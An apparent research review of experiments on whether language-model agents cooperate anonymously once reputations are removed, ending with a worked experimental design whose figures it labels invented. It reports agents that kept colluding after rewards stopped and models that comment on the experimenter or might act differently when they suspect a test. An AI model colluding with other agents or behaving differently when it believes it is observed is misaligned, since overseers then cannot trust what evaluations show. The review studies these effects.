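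To find out whether cooperation persists without reputations, researchers have to let agents learn to rely on them and then remove the reputations. The students in Zurich went through a similar change when they lost their public score halfway through, although they knew about it in advance.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a parallel case with language models, though it concerns collusion rather than reputation. Agents started colluding when rewarded for it, and then the reward stopped without notice. Pairs of DeepSeek and Gemini agents kept colluding in every episode. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents colluded in 78 percent of episodes, compared with 83 percent when the reward continued. Some agents colluded even after reading a notice that the rewards had ended. The paper attributes this persistence to the agents' memory.

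A language-model agent's habit can be stored either in its network, which training changes, or in the record of past rounds in its prompt. Starting a new conversation erases the record but not the effects of training, so experimenters who find that cooperation persisted need to state which of the two they left in place.

A test of whether cooperation persists also needs agents that cooperate before their reputations are removed. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* showed that reputations alone don't guarantee this. Removing reputations from agents that already defect would change almost nothing, and a researcher who reported only how much cooperation fell could mistake the small drop for robustness.

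### When the prompt asks for selfishness

Zhu and colleagues instruct their agents to be self-interested, and their prisoner's dilemma prompt adds that the welfare of others "carries no intrinsic weight". A model that follows these instructions would stop helping when nobody is watching, whether it has a strong inclination to help strangers or none. A collapse of cooperation under this prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model cooperates only for strategic reasons.

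Researchers have good reasons to tell agents to maximize their own points. Zhu and colleagues give agents the same goal with and without gossip, so the goal can't explain the difference between the two versions. Tewolde and colleagues, who also give this instruction, note that a game is a real dilemma only if its payoffs capture everything the agent cares about.

Suppose an agent values each point its partner gains at w times a point of its own. Helping takes c points from the agent and gives the partner b points, so the agent prefers to help whenever wb > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, as in Zhu and colleagues' donation game, an agent with w above 0.2 would help every anonymous stranger. Telling the agent to care only about its own points sets w to 0. The experiment can then test whether the agent works out when cooperating will earn it more points, but it can't measure w, which is closer to what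 people mean when they ask whether an agent is selfish.

A prompt that states no goal can still suggest one. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents no explicit goal in a repeated public goods game. But they showed each agent its cumulative payoff and its rank in earlier rounds, and asked it to "reason deeply about the best strategy", so a model could easily take the game for a competition.

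The single-game prompts in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) don't name a goal either. They say that everything not covered by the rules, including future interaction, is uncertain, so a selfish model might cooperate in case it meets the same partner again.

### Why cooperation might survive

A model that keeps helping when nobody can find out may give weight to its partner's gains, or it may have failed to account for the points it loses by helping.

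Li and Shirado found some evidence for the second explanation. Their public goods game has the same rules as Milinski's, but with 100 points instead of €1, so a player who contributes loses a net 50 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its contributions fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it contributed a third of the time. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

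GPT-4o may have contributed only until it worked out the payoffs. But the reasoning could also have introduced a new goal. In one of Li and Shirado's examples, the model's last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to look after itself.

The experimenter could check comprehension by asking the model what it would earn from each choice. If the model correctly answers that contributing would leave it 50 points worse off and still contributes, it hasn't overlooked the incentive.

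Some cooperation may also be imitation. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the team suspects that the game is either simple enough for them or especially common in their training text. In a repeated version of their game, Li and Shirado didn't tell the agents that more rounds would follow, partly because models may have read that cooperation is the best approach in repeated games.

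Rewording the prompt is one way to test for imitation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their prompt as a story for two models, one that usually cooperated and one that usually defected, and both behaved much as before. But a model might recognise a familiar game from its rules even when the story is new. Changing the payoffs until the familiar answer makes no sense would be more informative. If a donor gives up 5 points in a donation game and the recipient gains only 1, a model that still helps is probably following a rule rather than weighing what the help is worth.

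Similarity to people doesn't settle the question either. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine open-weight models with people who played a prisoner's dilemma in a large network. In the model selected for closer study, cooperation declined early and then stabilised, as it did among people. But the model's agents differed less from one another than people do, and their cooperation depended differently on circumstances.

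### Playing against a copy

In many of these experiments, all players are copies of the same model. That gives even a selfish agent a possible reason to cooperate anonymously, because it may expect the other copies to make the same choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability m. Cooperating then earns 3m points on average, and defecting earns m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m, so cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Under standard game theory, this argument fails because the agent's choice doesn't affect its partner's, and defecting earns 1 or 2 points more whichever choice the partner makes. But a model might use the argument anyway, and hiding individual names wouldn't prevent that, because the agent only has to know that its partner is the same model.

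In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models behave differently when they think they are playing themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points and decided how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60 percent before they split it evenly. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed, but 1.6 points if the partner matched the contribution.

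Long and Teplica told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. In the first two experiments, no model played itself. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. The models were also told to put the group first, told to put themselves first, or given only the rules. The table shows how much more a model contributed per round in the first experiment when told it was playing itself, for games in which both players had the same goal.

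| Model | Both put the group first | Rules only | Both put themselves first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |

The increases in the last column would follow if selfish models counted on a copy to match their contributions. The decreases in the first column are harder to explain, since a model that puts the group first should contribute regardless of its partner. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of defection.

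The effect was also fragile. In the second experiment, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models of their opponent in every round and no longer asked for reasoning. Contributions then differed by at most 1.3 points, and when both players put themselves first, Llama and Qwen contributed slightly less to a supposed copy instead of more. In the third experiment, four real copies played together, and Claude Sonnet 4 agents that put the group first now contributed up to 2.5 points more when told they were playing copies.

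The models rarely mentioned that they were playing themselves, so we can't tell whether the argument about matching choices influenced them. But in the first experiment, changing the goal the models were given reversed the effect of a partner's identity. An experimenter who has copies of one model play each other and tells them to be selfish might find anonymous cooperation that would disappear with other partners or a different goal.

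### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Researchers disagree about whether training models to reason makes them less cooperative. Li and Shirado compared four pairs of models, each pair from the same developer, in single games with 100 trials for each combination. The table shows the number of trials in which each model cooperated.

| Models without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
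| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the difference varied greatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

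Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Each round, they first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't. Four models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while five reasoning models or settings contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. The researchers ran two of the five only once because of the cost.

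This game also removed lasting reputations by giving the agents new numbers every round. The high contributions of the first four models may still have been rewarded, because members of the group with rewards and punishments saw each other's contributions for the current round and could reward them at once.

Zhu and colleagues dispute that reasoning makes models less cooperative. They argue that reasoning models respond more strongly to incentives, so they cooperate when a good reputation benefits them and defect when it doesn't. Li and Shirado's single games fit both views, because defecting always earned more in them. When Li and Shirado later had groups of four play ten rounds, o1 cooperated more often with GPT-4o than with copies of itself, so it didn't defect regardless of its partners. But groups of four GPT-4o agents earned over five times as much as groups of four o1 agents.

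The results of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are harder to explain as skill at following incentives. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if all contributed everything and 40 if none contributed anything. Groups of o1-mini earned 39.8, slightly less than if none had contributed, while the four models without special training earned between 41.4 and 48.1.

The prompts may explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues told agents that could gossip that every message would stay visible to all future agents and might affect how others treat the donor. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left agents to work out how a contribution might benefit them later. Reasoning models may find a long-term benefit mainly when the prompt points to it. Jung and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reminded Qwen3-8B about its total score.

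Tewolde and colleagues found that the newer models in their single games defected with or without reasoning. They speculate that this happened because developers now train all their models on text from earlier reasoning models, but the goal in the study's prompt may also have contributed.

GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time in Li and Shirado's public goods game but only about 20 percent of the time in Tewolde and colleagues'. In both games, a player got back half of what it contributed, so it lost the same share by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues used three players instead of four and a smaller multiplier, and they asked GPT-4o to reason in writing and to maximize its points. In Li and Shirado's experiment, written reasoning alone had lowered GPT-4o's contribution rate to 33 percent, so it could explain most of the gap, and the goal and the other differences could explain the rest.

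How much a model cooperates can depend heavily on the game itself. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's public goods game, but it contributed 14.3 of its 20 tokens on average in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, which had 15 rounds with rewards and punishments. Neither study gave it a goal.

Researchers also differ on which models count as reasoning models. Two of the four reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment are "Instruct" versions, but Tewolde and colleagues classify a smaller Instruct model from the same Qwen3 family as a model without reasoning. The best evidence for Zhu and colleagues' view is therefore their comparison of DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without reasoning. The model completely stopped helping when later points counted for little, but only if it reasoned first.

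By contrast, Jung and colleagues found that their reasoning models cooperated more often than their chat models with strangers they knew nothing about (60 percent against 20). But if each rate comes from only ten choices, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The other experiments provide much stronger evidence, but they don't show that reasoning has the same effect for every model, goal and game.

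### The experimenter as an audience

Even a player who is anonymous to the other players may still have the experimenter as an audience. Semmann and colleagues could mix up their students' cables, but no one can run a language model without receiving its answers. Jung and colleagues tell a model that its choice "will not be recorded", which is true only within the game. Li and Shirado begin every session by telling the model that it is taking part in a study.

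Models sometimes comment on the person behind the prompt. In Long and Teplica's first experiment, the prompt repeated the rules every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes questioned the repetition in its written reasoning. That reasoning used "the human" or a similar phrase 53 times in 35 rounds. In one case, the model interpreted the repetition as a sign that the human wanted it to reconsider its strategy. In another game, it described the latest reminder as the seventh.

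These remarks occurred in a tiny share of rounds, and only when the model thought it was playing itself. But a model might react to the experimenter without writing about it, so a lack of such remarks doesn't prove that the model believed the prompt.

If a model doubts a promise of anonymity, the measured effect of anonymity will be smaller. Suppose anonymity lowers a model's cooperation by 30 percentage points when the model believes the promise and not at all when it doesn't. If the model believes the promise in half of the trials, the measured drop will be only 15 points.

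A model that recognises a test could also change its behaviour in other ways. It might cooperate in every trial because it expects the experimenter to approve, and the resulting high surviving share would be weak evidence about ordinary use. Or it might treat the game as an exam question and defect, which is the textbook answer for a single prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation could then be low even in a model that would help strangers outside the laboratory.

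Experimenters can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested by promising only what is true, for instance that no other player will learn of its choice. They can also set the dilemma in an ordinary task, such as cancelling restaurant bookings in time for someone else to use the table. To see whether suspicion affects choices, they could show the same prompts to a separate copy of the model, ask how much each one looks like a test, and check whether the more test-like prompts lead to different choices.

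### A worked example of a better test

An experiment could address several of these problems together. All the results in this example are invented.

The researchers start with 12 populations of language-model agents and train them further on the points they earn in a donation game where everyone can see names and past choices. Once the agents help reliably, the researchers freeze the networks and erase the agents' memories of earlier games. The agents need to understand language so that they can read a notice that something has changed, which agents like those of Song and colleagues couldn't do.

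In the test, the researchers vary two things independently. A donor either sees the recipient's name and past choices or sees neither. A notice then truthfully states whether future donors will learn of this donor's choice. The researchers also vary the goal in the prompt. The table shows the share of donors who help.

| Goal in the prompt | Recipient named, choice recorded | Recipient named, not recorded | Recipient hidden, choice recorded | Recipient hidden, not recorded |
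| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Own points | 75% | 20% | 45% | 10% |
| The group's points | 95% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

When agents have no goal, recording a donor's choice raises helping by 20 percentage points if the recipient has a name and by 10 if not, an average of 15. Naming the recipient raises helping by 30 points when choices are recorded and by 20 when they aren't, an average of 25. The results below for the other goals use the same calculation. The surviving share is the last column of the first table divided by its first column of percentages.

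| Goal in the prompt | Effect of recording | Effect of naming the recipient | Surviving share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 points | 25 points | 0.50 |
| Own points | 45 points | 20 points | 0.13 |
| The group's points | 2.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.93 |

With the same agents, an experimenter who used only the second goal would report that cooperation collapses without reputation, and one who used only the third would report that it barely changes.

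To measure persistence, the researchers need to compare the agents that lost their reputations with the original model, before any training in the game, and with separate populations trained without names or records. In every test, recipients are hidden, choices are unrecorded and the prompt gives no goal. Suppose the original model helps 25 percent of the time, the populations trained without names or records help 10 percent, and the agents that lost their reputations still help 40 percent. The 30-point difference between the last two is an estimate of how much earlier experience with reputations still matters.

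To check comprehension, the researchers give copies of the agents the same prompts and ask whether future donors will learn of the choice, because asking the agents themselves beforehand might influence what they do. Suppose 30 percent of the copies wrongly answer yes when the choice isn't recorded. If agents with this misunderstanding help as often as those whose choices are recorded (80 percent), the 60 percent in the first row combines agents that understood the notice with agents that didn't. The rate x among those that understood follows from 0.7x + 0.3 × 80 = 60, which gives about 51 percent. With named recipients, recording would then raise helping by about 29 points among agents that understand it, instead of 20.

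The experiment needs 12 populations because agents that learn together can settle on different habits from one population to the next. If the effect of recording varies between populations with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the average is 12/√12, or about 3.5 points. An effect of 15 points would then be clearly different from zero. It would be harder to tell whether recording matters more for named recipients. The difference in effect is 10 points in the first row, but its standard error would be roughly twice as large, about 7 points.

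The researchers could then repeat the anonymous trials with recipients from another model family and tell the donors about the change. If helping fell from 40 to 15 percent, most of the cooperation that remained without reputation would have depended on the donors playing with copies of themselves.
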